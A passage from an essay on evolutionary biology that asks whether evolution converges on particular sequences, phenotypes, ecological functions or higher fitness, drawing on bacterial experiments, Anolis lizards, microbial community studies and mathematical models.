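In general, then, evolution converges only weakly on sequences. The exceptions are easier to understand with a standard approximation. Suppose beneficial mutations are rare enough to take over one at a time, and mutation i arises at rate μᵢ and gives a small advantage sᵢ. The probability that it is the next to take over is about

pᵢ = μᵢsᵢ / Σⱼ μⱼsⱼ,

and two replicate populations take the same next step with probability Σ pᵢ². With 850 equally likely mutations, that is about one in 850. With three, it is one in three. Repetition can also be high if there are many options but one of them is much more beneficial, or arises much more often, than the others.

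In an experiment that Lobkovsky and Koonin describe, *E. coli* evolved resistance to the antibiotic trimethoprim only through mutations in *folA* and the DNA that controls that gene, and these mutations appeared in nearly the same order each time. Mutations in about a dozen genes could help against two other antibiotics, and populations seldom shared the same ones.

Several of the most striking repeats have a different cause, which is that the winning mutation arises first. For example, Horton, Flanagan and colleagues (2021), in *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built*, removed the ability to swim from the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and selected for its return. In 23 of 24 populations, the same single DNA letter changed. The usual mutant won only 4 of 15 races against two alternatives, even though such repeatability looks like a very strong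 attractor. When the team made six silent changes to the DNA near the site, which left the protein the same, the favoured mutation no longer appeared at all. Making the reverse changes in a related strain raised the mutation's frequency there from zero to 80 per cent.

Farr, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *An extreme mutational hotspot in nlpD depends on transcriptional induction of rpoS*, found another case in the same species and measured the bias. The same single-letter change evolved in 137 of 153 populations, and that letter mutates about 5,000 times as often as expected. If one of 850 equally useful mutations occurred 5,000 times as often as each of the others, the formula predicts that it would come first in about 85 per cent of populations. Farr and colleagues also started 54 populations from a strain with a different three-letter sequence at that position. The same kind of mutant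 evolved in 38 of them, but through a mutation at the original site in only 8.

Flint's definition depends only on where a system goes, so it would count these sequences as targets, at least for the original strains. But if the measure weights genotypes by how often mutation produces them, a 5,000-fold higher rate lowers the score by about 12 bits. The sequence also may not be a good one. Flanagan, Horton and Taylor (2023), in *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments*, found that when nutrients were scarce, most of the alternative mutations produced better swimmers than the hotspot mutation did.

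### Starting from different genotypes

*Function-specific epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories towards antibiotic resistance* (Petrungaro, Fink and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the width of a basin in living bacteria. The team took 258 strains of *E. coli*, each missing a different gene, and evolved three populations of each strain under each of three antibiotics for up to three weeks. They sequenced mostly strains whose resistance had developed unusually, which should understate how repeatable the process is. The basin is still wide at the level of genes, because the gene that changed most often did so in up to 68 per cent of populations, and the runner-up in more than half.

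Some starting genotypes don't lead to the usual mutations, however. Bacteria without the gene *lon* never acquired mutations in the four genes that usually change under the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. Yet when Petrungaro and colleagues deleted *lon* from bacteria that had already evolved resistance, the bacteria stayed almost as resistant as before. Populations that began without *lon* therefore failed to reach the usual end state, even though it gives resistance without the gene. The same was true of most of the other deletions they tested in this way, and the mechanism is still unclear.

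Even populations with very small genomes can evolve some of the same complete sequences without converging on them. Bons, Chabas and colleagues (2026), in *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment*, followed four populations of φX174, a virus that infects bacteria and has a genome of only about 5,300 letters, for 412 generations. Among 884 genotypes, they found 26 complete genomes that had evolved independently in more than one population, and their simulations showed that neutral evolution would not produce so much repetition. Still, most genotypes occurred in only one population, and none of the 26 was ever the most common genotype in any population where it appeared.

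Conditions in all of these experiments were more constant than in nature, which probably favours repetition. *Experimental evolution reveals contrasting adaptive landscapes in lab and field environments* compares how *Curtobacterium* bacteria evolved in the laboratory and in the field. Mutations occurred repeatedly in a few genes in the laboratory but were spread over more of the genome in the field. Many of the field mutations that recurred were between genes.

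## Does evolution converge on particular phenotypes?

Populations that share few mutations can still evolve the same traits. Some of this extra agreement in traits is automatic, by the data processing inequality, so it has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance.

Mountain birds provide a good test because the air at high altitude contains little oxygen, and haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, can compensate by binding it more tightly. Biologists compared 28 pairs of highland and lowland Andean birds, measuring the oxygen pressure at which their purified haemoglobin was half full. In 22 pairs, the highland bird's main type of haemoglobin bound oxygen significantly more tightly. But few of these increases came from the same amino acid changes at the positions biochemists had expected, and the repeated changes that did contribute were at only four positions.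 The University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2018) later reported the same pattern in birds from several mountain ranges.

The researchers also rebuilt the haemoglobin of extinct ancestors. A mutation at one position made the haemoglobin of the ancestor of a group called flowerpiercers bind oxygen more tightly, but had no detectable effect in the common ancestor of all living birds. Other mutations over about 100 million years had apparently made it effective. Each lineage therefore evolved similar haemoglobin through its own set of helpful mutations.

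But "tighter than in the lowland relative" is a wide target. If a random change were as likely to tighten binding as to loosen it, half of all changes would hit the target, which makes it a one-bit target. The 28 pairs are strong evidence that selection pushes binding in one direction at high altitude, but not that it pushes toward a particular value or that binding would return to that value after a disturbance.

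### Lizards on four islands

*Anolis* lizards, or anoles, have converged on several traits at once. On the large Caribbean islands of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, they have evolved into habitat specialists called ecomorphs. Those that live on twigs, for example, have short legs and slender bodies and move slowly. Twig anoles on different islands are not closely related, so the same form evolved several times.

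Mahler, Ingram and colleagues (2013), in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations*, tested whether whole faunas converge, since a few lookalikes could be coincidence. According to Yong (2013), in *Lookalike Lizards and the Predictability of Evolution*, they measured traits including body, tail and leg length and the number of sticky toe pads in 100 of the 119 species on these islands. The typical species had a much closer match on another island than in simulations of random evolution. The team also fitted a landscape of adaptive peaks to the lizards' family tree. These peaks are combinations of traits that lineages seem to evolve toward, and unrelated lineages moved to the same ones more often than chance predicts. As Anole Annals' *World Congress Of Herpetology 7* (2012) notes, this method doesn't require sorting the species into ecomorphs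 beforehand, which removes one way of choosing the target to suit the result.

The match is incomplete. Jonathan Losos (2013), a member of the team, points out that Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles and that neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles. Some specialists evolved only once, such as a leaf-litter anole on Hispaniola and a group of snail-eating anoles on Cuba. Nobody measured fitness or moved a population off its peak, and the method infers the peaks from the traits that lineages evolved, so it provides better evidence of convergence than of recovery from perturbations.

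Whether two regions seem to have evolved the same phenotypes can depend on how many body types count as separate targets. In *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards*, Poe and Anderson (2019) measured nine traits in 336 anole species from the islands and the mainland, and used a clustering program to sort them into body types. Four groupings met their statistical criteria, with 8, 18, 27 and 73 types. In the coarsest grouping, 63 per cent of the types occur both on islands and on the mainland, but in the finest only 38 per cent do.

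In a separate analysis of four traits, Poe and Anderson found 74 shifts between body types, 60 of them to types that evolved more than once. Convergence was about as common on the mainland as on the islands, so it does not require similar islands. The mainland may offer many of the same ways of life, or anole bodies may vary more easily in some directions than in others.

The lizards' proteins don't show the same convergence. In *Phenotypic Convergence Is Not Mirrored at the Protein Level*, Corbett-Detig, Russell and colleagues compared 11,747 genes in 12 species, four from each of three ecomorphs. Species of the same ecomorph shared no more identical amino acid changes than species of different ecomorphs did. The comparison left out the DNA that controls when genes are active, which could strongly affect body shape. However, later sequencing of nearly all anole species found signs of parallel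 selection, some of it in genes that regulate limb development.

Protein sequences can also converge without any obvious match in traits. In *Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time*, Berger, Stoilova and colleagues (2026) studied 86 species of jellyfish and their relatives. Selection had produced identical amino acid changes more often than expected by chance, even in lineages that separated over 600 million years ago. In the wider group, eyes evolved at least nine times, and 41 lineages lost the free-swimming stage. Yet pairs of species that shared one of these traits had no more identical changes than other pairs. Berger and colleagues attribute most of the changes to pressures particular to each lineage, such as infections or toxins. An observer who recorded only eyes and body form would miss these pressures.

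### Which traits, and how many

Researchers can compare many traits in bacterial populations whose history they know. The 115 *E. coli* populations that evolved in the heat shared only about a fifth of their mutated genes, but all adapted. In *The phenotypic signature of adaptation to thermal stress in Escherichia coli*, Hug and Gaut (2015) took one clone from each population and ran 94 tests of which nutrients it could use and which chemicals it could withstand. They ran the same tests on the ancestor at its usual 37 °C and at the stressful 42.2 °C.

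This design resembles Flint's test of recovery because it checks whether evolution restores the ancestor's traits after heat disturbs them. Because many of the tests overlapped, Hug and Gaut combined them into nine independent measures and compared each clone with the ancestor on each. The table omits comparisons that could not distinguish the possible outcomes.

| Outcome for the evolved clone | Share of comparisons | Share of variation in traits |
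|---|---|---|
| Still like the heat-stressed ancestor | 35% | 28% |
| Partly restored | 22% | 36% |
| Fully restored | 18% | 18% |
| Moved beyond either state of the ancestor | 25% | 18% |

Some restoration appears in 40 per cent of comparisons if all count equally, and in 54 per cent if they are weighted by how much of the variation each measure explains. Hug and Gaut use the weighted figure and conclude that restoration predominates. That is reasonable, but only about a third of the restored variation was *fully* restored.

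Clones with a mutation in *rpoB* and those with one in *rho* were about equally fit in the heat, but they differed in 23 of the 94 tests, especially in their sensitivity to chemicals, and also fared differently in the cold. Both groups would be in the same state if it were defined only by growth at 42.2 °C, but not if it also included salt tolerance. Many of the tests may have had no bearing on survival in the heat, so the differences could be side effects that selection never acted on.

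Those populations all had the same ancestor, but testing for a basin requires different starting points. In *Effects of Genetic and Physiological Divergence on the Evolution*, Kempher, Tao and colleagues (2020) used three founders of the bacterium *Desulfovibrio vulgaris*: an original strain and two of its descendants, one that had spent 1,200 generations in salty conditions and one that had spent 1,200 in normal conditions. Six populations from each founder then evolved for 1,000 generations at 41 °C. At the start, the fastest founder grew 39 per cent faster than the slowest. By the end, the largest gap between the groups' average growth rates was 9 per cent, even though populations with different founders had acquired noticeably different mutations. Chance had no detectable effect on growth rate, but it had a large effect on success in direct competition, where two of the six populations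 from the salt-adapted founder did much better than the other four.

Evolution in a uniform environment doesn't always converge on one phenotype. In *The multiplicity of divergence mechanisms in a single evolving population* (2012), Maharjan, Ferenci and colleagues grew eight populations from a single *E. coli* strain with a constant, limited supply of glucose. After about three weeks, they tested about 40 cells from each population for three traits and found 11 combinations of these traits. Every population contained several combinations, but none was present in all eight. Some cells did better when they were rare, which would keep a single type from taking over.

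As a rule, comparing more traits makes a complete match less likely but more informative. Suppose that two evolved populations match on any given trait 90 per cent of the time and unrelated ones 50 per cent of the time, independently for each trait. The evolved populations then match on all of ten traits 35 per cent of the time, and the unrelated ones 0.1 per cent of the time. A complete match on ten traits is therefore much stronger evidence for a shared target than a match on one. With 94 traits, a complete match would almost never occur, even between evolved populations.

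### When competition moves the target

The evidence so far comes mostly from endpoints. Phenotypes might also never settle, because the traits that selection favours can depend on the traits a population already has (frequency-dependent selection). For example, a preference for one kind of food is more advantageous when few others share it.

Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, modelled its effects on organisms with d traits, x₁ to x_d. The environment can support the most individuals when every trait is zero. A rare mutant with slightly different traits spreads if it competes well enough against the current population, and the population then takes on the mutant's traits. Many such small steps give

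dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ + Σⱼₖ aᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ − xᵢ³.

The last term comes from the environment and pulls every trait toward zero. The two sums come from competition. The coefficient bᵢⱼ, for example, describes how the current value of trait j affects the advantage of a higher value of trait i. Without competition, every population ends up at zero, which is a textbook attractor.

A single trait always settles, because each value of the trait allows only one direction of movement, so it can never turn back. Two traits can circle each other. Consider the case

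dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ − x₁³ and dx₂/dt = x₂ − x₁ − x₂³.

A positive x₂ pushes x₁ up, but a positive x₁ pushes x₂ down, so the rise of the first trait gradually removes the conditions that favoured it. The only resting point is where both traits are zero, and populations near it move away and circle it forever. With three or more traits, the path need not repeat and can be chaotic, so that populations with almost identical traits at the start come to have quite different ones.

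Ispolatov and Doebeli drew 50 random sets of coefficients for each number of traits and ran the model from random starting points. Chaos became common at about 15 traits and predominated from about 35, and above 75 almost no populations settled or cycled regularly. *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (Doebeli and Ispolatov, 2017) used a version without the second sum. The share of random models that settled was about 85 per cent with two traits, 81 per cent with three and 74 per cent with four.

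Populations with more evolving traits are less likely to settle at a resting point, because the point attracts only if a population returns to it after a push in *every* direction. Ispolatov and Doebeli estimate that the chance of returning after a push in any given direction is about 85 per cent. If directions are independent, the chance of returning from all of them is 44 per cent with five traits and 0.3 per cent with 35.

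A chaotic population could still meet Flint's definition if the target is broad enough. The −xᵢ³ terms bring extreme phenotypes back into a limited region, whatever the coefficients. If the basin includes those extremes, the region is a small target by comparison, and the population reaches it and returns to it. But with 15 or more traits, most chaotic populations eventually visit nearly the whole region, so they have no narrower target inside it.

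Whether real evolution is chaotic in this way depends on how many traits affect competition and how strongly they interact. Ispolatov and Doebeli argue that many traits do, since even bacteria have very complex metabolisms. They acknowledge that direct data are scarce and that their equations aren't derived from the biology of any particular organism, but they argue that any competition model of this general type has approximately the same form. Their use of random coefficients is a weaker part of the argument, because real interactions may have a structure that makes evolution more likely to settle. Chaos could also be hard to detect. Two populations usually diverge in only a few combinations of traits at first, so an observer who tracks two traits may see the populations stay similar for a long time.

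In the 2017 model, a species can also split into several. As the number of species grows, their traits at first tend to change more, but they tend to settle once the community is nearly full. The result is a set of species with different phenotypes, which resembles the anoles of a Caribbean island more than a single best phenotype would.

### Phenotypes that many genotypes make

Populations may also converge on a phenotype because mutation produces it often. RNA is a convenient example because a computer can predict from a sequence which letters will pair up, and so what shape the molecule will fold into. Many sequences fold into the same shape, and some shapes have far more sequences than others. Biologists call the rule that assigns phenotypes to genotypes the genotype-phenotype map, and they call it biased when genotypes are spread this unevenly across phenotypes.

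In *The Arrival of the Frequent* (2014), Schaper and Louis analysed how bias affects an evolving population. If a fraction F of all sequences fold into a given shape, the average time until that shape first appears in a population is roughly proportional to 1/F. This time can differ between shapes by many orders of magnitude. In their simulations, common shapes took over populations even when much fitter but rarer shapes were reachable, because the fitter ones did not arise in time.

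This effect can be strong. In the formula from the last section, a mutation's chance of taking over next is proportional to its rate times its advantage. Suppose one shape arises 10,000 times as often as another but has only a hundredth of its advantage. The common shape would take over first about 99 per cent of the time, so nearly all replicate populations would converge on the worse shape.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) propose a reason why certain phenotypes are common, in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*. A symmetrical or repetitive structure takes less information to specify, so more genotypes can encode it. They estimate that the probability P of getting a phenotype from a random genotype has an upper limit of the form

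P ≤ 2^(−aK − b),

where K is the approximate length of the phenotype's shortest description, and a and b are constants for the map. The limit falls exponentially as phenotypes become more complex, although a simple phenotype can still be rare. They found the expected bias in RNA shapes, in clusters of proteins and in a model of genes that regulate one another.

Bias therefore affects how large a target is. If one of a map's 1,000 shapes accounts for half of all sequences, that shape is a target of about 10 bits when each shape counts equally, but one bit when each sequence does. Two sequences drawn at random would both fold into it a quarter of the time, without any selection.

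Developmental bias is harder to measure in whole animals than in RNA, whose shapes are much simpler than legs or wings. In *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton*, Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2020) looked for one possible source of this bias in anoles. If young lizards' skeletons grew differently on different perches, and always in a useful direction, separate lineages could have evolved the same forms partly because of how they develop. The skeletons of 95 species had diverged in similar ways on different islands. But the effect of perches on growth differed between species and did not consistently help the lizards move, so this kind of bias probably doesn't explain the ecomorphs.

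### How much selection can specify

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik combine these points in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They compare a population under selection with one that has only mutation and drift, and measure the relative entropy between the two, in bits. One can calculate it for the state of the whole population (how common every genotype is), for a genotype drawn from the population, or for that genotype's phenotype. The three quantities obey

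D(population) ≥ D(genotype) ≥ D(phenotype).

A population can hold far more information than any organism in it, as the ten-site genome shows. If selection gives every member of a population exactly five ones, the genotype and phenotype each hold 2.0 bits. If the N members would vary independently without selection, the probability that all of them have five ones by chance is (252/1,024)^N, so the population holds 2.0 × N bits, or about 200 bits for a population of 100. If the members were always identical copies, the population would hold only 2.0 bits.

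These quantities limit how small a target selection can reliably reach. If mutation and drift alone would put a phenotype in the target with probability q, selection needs at least log₂(1/q) bits at the phenotype level to put it there every time. So if selection has accumulated D bits, any target it reaches reliably must have a probability of at least 2^(−D) without selection.

Hledík and colleagues also show that population-level information can't grow faster than the population size times the cost of selection. One measure of the cost is V, the variance in relative fitness, which is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average. In a simple model, each of N offspring draws a parent at random, with fitter parents more likely to be drawn. Each draw adds at most log₂(1 + V) bits, so a generation adds at most

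N log₂(1 + V) bits.

With 1,000 individuals and a variance of 0.01, the bound is about 14 bits. It holds for any pattern of selection, mutation and recombination, but it is loose, because much of this information may concern the exact mix of genotypes and never affect the typical phenotype.

Maintaining information also takes selection, because mutation and drift keep eroding it. Hledík and colleagues find that it takes a lot of selection to hold one site to one of two variants, but little to maintain one bit of information spread over many sites that selection influences only weakly. Information about traits that depend on many genes, such as leg length, can be stored this way.

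Suppose a trait is the number of ones at 1,000 sites, and selection raises its average from 500 to 547. Only about one random genome in 600 has at least that many ones, so the trait has changed a great deal. But each site has a one 54.7 per cent of the time instead of 50, and carries less than a hundredth of a bit of information. If two separate populations evolve this average, a genome from one will match a genome from the other at about 50.4 per cent of sites, compared with 50 per cent for two random genomes.

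## Does evolution converge on the same ecological functions?

Two populations can differ in their genes and many of their traits and still fill the same ecological role, such as consuming the same sugar. When several species can fill one role, ecologists call this functional redundancy. Where redundancy is common, a community (all the organisms living in one place) could lose some species in a disturbance, gain others, and return to the same functions. Evolution might then converge on a target defined by functions even if it doesn't converge on one defined by genes or species.

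Most of the evidence comes from bacteria, because researchers can grow hundreds of communities side by side. They usually use serial transfer, in which they let a culture grow, move a small part of it to fresh food, and repeat.

### Two roles on one sugar

In *Functional attractors in microbial community assembly*, Estrela, Vila and colleagues (2022) set out to explain a pattern from their group's earlier experiment. The group had grown bacteria from 12 samples of soil and leaves with glucose as the only carbon source, moving one part in 125 to fresh medium every two days. After 12 transfers, or about 84 generations, hundreds of types of bacteria had fallen to 17 or fewer per community. The surviving species differed between samples, and often between communities started from the same sample. But the same two families, Enterobacteriaceae (which include *E. coli*) and Pseudomonadaceae, dominated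 almost every community.

To find out why, Estrela and colleagues isolated 73 strains and measured their growth. The Enterobacteriaceae grew faster on glucose (0.72 per hour on average, against 0.47) and released acetate and other acids as waste. The Pseudomonadaceae grew faster on acetate (0.31 against 0.19). The team calls these two roles fermenters and respirators. If one family was missing, another with a similar metabolism took its place. When the team transferred a small test community every 12 hours instead of every 48, too little acid built up and the respirators generally died out, so the outcome depends on the transfer schedule as well as the food.

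A simple model, in which fermenters take all the glucose and respirators take all the acetate, predicts 0.31 respirators per fermenter, and the observed median was 0.29. The ratio was similar on three other sugars and higher on two foods that bacteria cannot ferment. This is good evidence that the food determines the target.

The communities resemble each other less than the medians suggest. In the middle half of the communities, the ratio ran from 0.17 to 0.69, so respirators made up 15 to 41 per cent of the two groups combined. Counting families instead of roles gives almost the same range, 0.15 to 0.70.

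The team then started 92 communities from a single sample and transferred them 18 times.

| Main respirator | Communities | Median respirators per fermenter |
|---|---|---|
| *Alcaligenes* | 65 | 0.56 |
| *Pseudomonas* | 12 | 0.15 |
| Hardly any respirators | 15 | 0.002 |

Of the 92 communities, 77 reached the target if it is defined as any community with a substantial share of both fermenters and respirators. Defining the target as a particular ratio of the two gives at least two attractors, because the ratio depends on which respirator survived. Estrela and colleagues mapped the basins by mixing two respirators in different starting amounts with one fermenter. The respirators rarely coexisted, and their starting amounts determined which one survived.

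The 15 communities without respirators may not have finished changing, since change is slow near the boundary between two basins. When the team repeated the experiment and mixed 93 communities during the first 12 transfers, all of them ended up with both roles, and their median ratio was 0.40. But mixing also spreads species from one community to another, so this agreement is weak evidence of a shared target. When the team instead added newcomers from the original sample, 92 of 93 communities ended up with both roles, this time with *Pseudomonas* as the main respirator in 88.

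### Digesters and acidity

In *Environmental selection constrains metabolic network architecture despite taxonomic turnover*, Jourdain, Leininger and colleagues (2026) studied microbes from anaerobic digesters, sealed tanks in which microbes turn waste into methane. They grew four samples from digesters in Germany and Switzerland at three levels of acidity on several diets, with eight weekly transfers (about 30 generations). They then trained a program to guess which sample a community came from. It was right 75 per cent of the time when given the genera present, but only 53 per cent when given the phyla, which are much broader groups.

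This decline looks like convergence at the coarser level, but some decline was expected even without convergence because, by the data processing inequality, hiding detail can never help an ideal guesser. The change over time is better evidence of convergence. After one week, communities mostly resembled others from the same digester, but after eight weeks they grouped mainly by acidity and food. Their chemistry also followed acidity. Under acid conditions they accumulated lactate and made almost no methane, while near neutral they made methane. Changing the acidity is therefore a way to retarget the system.

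Redundancy varied between functions. Many members of a community carried the genes for fermenting sugar, but very few carried those for making methane.

### Communities that stay different

Convergence tends to fail for rare abilities. Bittleston, Gralka and colleagues (2020), in *Context-dependent dynamics lead to the assembly of functionally distinct microbial communities*, collected bacteria from ten pitcher plants, which trap and digest insects. They fed the bacteria ground crickets and moved half of each culture to fresh medium every three days, 21 times in all. The communities soon produced carbon dioxide at about the same rate. But after 63 days they still differed in how well they broke down chitin, the tough material in insect shells, and in which of 31 test substances they could use. Only one community grew on salicylic acid, and only that community contained a particular strain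 of *Burkholderia* able to do so.

A second set of cultures from the same ten plants developed much like the first, so the differences came mainly from the starting communities rather than from chance during the run. This is what we would expect if the communities began in separate basins.

Selection in this experiment was milder than on glucose. Replacing half of a culture requires only one doubling per transfer, or 21 in total, and crickets offer many kinds of food. Missing species also could not arrive from outside. But strong selection may still leave some dependence on starting points, as the *Alcaligenes* and *Pseudomonas* communities show. *Replicating community dynamics reveals how initial composition shapes the functional outcomes* also finds tipping points, where small differences in starting composition lead to different functions under standard conditions.

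Even on glucose, convergence can be slow or absent. In *Diverse Microbial Communities Assemble on Both Recalcitrant and Labile Carbon Sources* (2026), Prabhakara, Zhao and colleagues grew bacteria from garden compost on glucose or cellulose, with five replicates of each, for four two-week rounds. On glucose, the dominant bacteria replaced one another within each round. By the fourth round, one strain of *Pseudomonas* was prominent in three replicates and scarce in the other two. Prabhakara and colleagues conclude that rapid, simple convergence on glucose depends on how researchers grow the cultures. They describe the earlier glucose cultures as shaken, but the main cultures in that work were left still, like their own. The number of transfers may matter more. Their cultures needed about 17 doublings to regrow after four transfers of a twentieth of each culture, compared with 84 doublings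 in the earlier experiment.

Prabhakara and colleagues' result counts against convergence on species more than on functions, because the functional profiles stayed fairly stable while the species changed. But they inferred most of these functions from a marker gene that identifies the bacteria, by looking up what related bacteria can do. Functions inferred this way are a coarse-graining of the species list, so we would expect them to vary less than the species do.

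### What would chance produce?

Broad categories can make convergence nearly automatic. If half the species in a large pool are fermenters and half are respirators, ten species drawn at random will include both roles 99.8 per cent of the time, so "both roles present" is a target of about 0.003 bits. If only one species in a hundred can digest chitin, ten random species will include a chitin digester about 10 per cent of the time, so the target is 3.4 bits. Convergence on respiration, which most bacteria in such cultures can perform, is therefore weak evidence of selection. It would have been much stronger evidence if all ten pitcher-plant communities had come to digest chitin equally well.

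The same problem affects comparisons of genes. In *Functional determinism amid taxonomic stochasticity*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the bacteria living around six strains of diatom, a single-celled alga. The species varied considerably between strains, but the functions of their genes varied much less. Deng and colleagues conclude that the algae select for functions, while chance largely determines which species are present. However, the most abundant functions included making amino acids and moving substances across the cell membrane, which almost all bacteria must do, so six random sets of bacteria would also match closely on these functions.

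A null model shows how much similarity to expect without the process in question. In *Linking stochastic assembly to functional potential, redundancy, and trait patterns*, Le Moigne, Andrei and Pernthaler (2026) grew 20 communities from the same lake water and built a null model for the 14 whose genomes they had recovered most fully. They shuffled which genomes were in each community 999 times, keeping the number of genomes and their abundances the same. The redundancy in the real communities largely reflected the overall pool of genomes. They also drew random sets from 28,714 reference genomes and found a similar ranking of functions, with genes for handling genetic information differing least between bacteria and genes for interacting with the environment and other microbes differing most.

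However, shuffling cannot detect selection that has already removed every species without some function from the pool. If the lake or the culture medium had done this, all the shuffled communities would have that function too. Comparing the pool with the reference genomes can reveal such selection, and Le Moigne and colleagues did find signs of it, with strength varying between functions.

Genes are also an imperfect guide to what a community does. Only seven of the 20 communities consumed cellobiose, a sugar made of two glucose units, although several of the others had the genes for it. The glucose experiments avoid some of these problems because the team measured growth and waste directly, and because the ratio of the two roles changed with the food. Random draws from the same samples would not produce that change.

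### Sorting species or evolving them

These experiments mostly show species sorting, in which some of the species already present multiply and others disappear. As in natural selection, types with higher growth rates become more common. But evolution also changes the species themselves, as mutations arise and spread within a lineage. The *E. coli* populations in the heat gained about 11 mutations in 2,000 generations. At that rate, a lineage would acquire only about half a mutation in the 84 generations on glucose.

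Sorting can only return a community to functions that some surviving species or newcomer already has. Evolution could in principle also restore a function that every member has lost, which would make the basin of attraction larger. To test this, one could remove all the fermenters or all the respirators, keep out newcomers, and check over thousands of generations whether the missing role evolves again.

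Some evidence from earlier sections does concern roles that evolved. Twig anoles evolved on different Caribbean islands, and the *E. coli* populations of Maharjan and colleagues each split into several types on glucose. The *E. coli* results show that evolution can create new types within a few weeks, but not necessarily the same ones each time.

### A model that includes mutation

*Eco-evolutionary dynamics lead to functionally robust and redundant communities* (Fant, Macocco and Grilli, 2026) models evolution and ecology together. Each strain can eat some foods and not others, and the more foods it can eat, the more energy it needs to maintain itself. Strains gain or lose these abilities by mutation, and can also gain them from other strains by gene transfer. For each food i, the functional state Fᵢ is the fraction of individuals that can eat it.

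From many starting communities, the fractions approached the same values:

Fᵢ = min(1, hᵢ / χN).

Here hᵢ is the supply of food i, including what cells release for one another, χ is the cost of each ability, and N is the total population, which satisfies

N = Σ hᵢ / (1 + χ Σ Fᵢ).

Suppose three foods arrive at rates of 10, 4 and 2, and χ is 1. Then N is 5. Every individual can eat the first food, 80 per cent can eat the second, and 40 per cent can eat the third. If fewer than 80 per cent could eat the second food, each individual with that ability would gain more from the food than it lost by having the ability, so these individuals would multiply until the advantage was gone.

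Different sets of strains can produce these fractions:

| Foods a strain can eat | Community 1 | Community 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 20% | 0% |
| First and second | 40% | 60% |
| First and third | 0% | 20% |
| All three | 40% | 20% |

Fant and colleagues explain the convergence with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that changes in only one direction as a system runs. If strains differ only in diet, and food levels adjust quickly, the quantity

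L = N(1 + χ Σ Fᵢ) − Σ hᵢ log(N Fᵢ)

never rises, and it is lowest at the predicted fractions. It contains no information about individual strains, so many communities can share the minimum.

In the full simulations, strains also differ slightly in general vigour, for example because some resist viruses better. Because of these differences, strains keep replacing one another after the fractions have settled. A community in the model therefore meets Flint's definition if we describe it by its functions, even though its strains keep changing. Differences in vigour of about 1 per cent hardly affect the fractions, but differences of 10 per cent disrupt them. At 60 per cent, the most vigorous strains determine what the community can eat, whatever the supply.

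Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to real evolution. The list of possible foods is fixed, and mutation can always restore a lost ability. These assumptions make the basin of attraction very wide, but in nature the ability to digest something like chitin may take many mutations to evolve. Fant and colleagues estimate that convergence would take 1,000 to 10,000 years in real microbes, so an experiment lasting a few weeks could not confirm it.

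### Ecological balance as a target

In a comment on Flint's essay, a reader proposed a target for life as a whole. The basin is every arrangement of a planet's matter that includes living things, and the target is those arrangements in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. For example, a predator that eats all its prey dies out too, and the remaining species settle into a new balance. The commenter notes that many balances are possible, so reaching one that includes intelligent animals would not mean that evolution had optimized for intelligence.

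The proposal correctly allows for many outcomes, but "roughly stable" needs a period and a tolerance. Predator and prey numbers that rise and fall in regular cycles can look unstable over a year but stable over a century. "Kinds" also needs a definition. In the model by Fant and colleagues, a community is stable if kinds are defined by which foods individuals can eat, but not if each strain is a kind. An arrangement of matter at one instant is neither stable nor unstable, so the target has to be the set of arrangements that will change little over some future period. Almost anything that settles down would reach such a target, as the billiard table does once we count every state in which the balls are still.

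The size of the target is also unknown, because it depends on what share of the *living* arrangements is balanced. If balance means that every species' population stays within 1 per cent for a century, the share may be very small. If balance means only that some plants, animals and microbes persist, the target could include most living planets that last.

Extinction causes a more basic problem. A planet whose only inhabitant is a starving predator belongs to the proposed basin because it contains life, but it soon becomes lifeless and never reaches the target. We could count a lifeless planet as balanced, since its populations stay at zero, but then the extinction of all life would count as a success. We could instead restrict the basin to arrangements from which life survives. Even then, a planet would count as fully recovered from a mass extinction as soon as the few remaining species stabilized.

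The proposal also does not depend on evolution. The bacteria on glucose reached stable communities within about 60 generations, mostly by species sorting. New mutations can destabilize such communities by producing a better competitor or a more efficient predator. A planet whose organisms reproduced without mutating might therefore reach the proposed target more easily than ours.

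## Does evolution move toward higher fitness?

Fitness is the coarsest of the four descriptions because it reduces a population to one number, its mean fitness. It also makes evolution look most like the square-root program. If mean fitness rises from any starting point, and rises again after a setback, then evolution has a direction even when genes and traits never settle.

### Two landscapes

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, and biologists now use the term for two things. One is a landscape of genotypes, like the one Papkou and colleagues measured for *folA*. The other is a landscape of populations, where each point represents how common each allele (variant of a gene) is and the height is the population's mean fitness.

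A population climbs the landscape of genotypes when a fitter mutant replaces its ancestor. It climbs the landscape of populations, where even a population with many genotypes is a single point, when its mean fitness rises from one generation to the next. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates the claim that populations come to rest only at peaks of this second landscape from the claim that selection moves them uphill until they do. Either could be true without the other. For example, a population might climb reliably and then stop before it reaches a peak.

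### When mean fitness must rise

Suppose that organisms reproduce asexually, and that an individual of type i leaves wᵢ descendants on average, whatever the rest of the population is like. If type i has share pᵢ, mean fitness is w̄ = Σ pᵢwᵢ. In the next generation type i has share pᵢwᵢ/w̄, so the new mean is Σ pᵢwᵢ²/w̄. The change is

Δw̄ = (Σ pᵢwᵢ² − w̄²) / w̄ = Var(w) / w̄,

which is the variance in fitness divided by its mean. Take two types with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.1 in equal numbers. The mean is 1.05, each type differs from it by 0.05, and the variance is 0.0025. Mean fitness therefore rises by 0.0025/1.05, to about 1.0524.

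A variance is never negative, so in this model mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit. Mean fitness is therefore a Lyapunov function. The flask of bacteria meets Flint's definition with "mean fitness close to 1.1" as its target.

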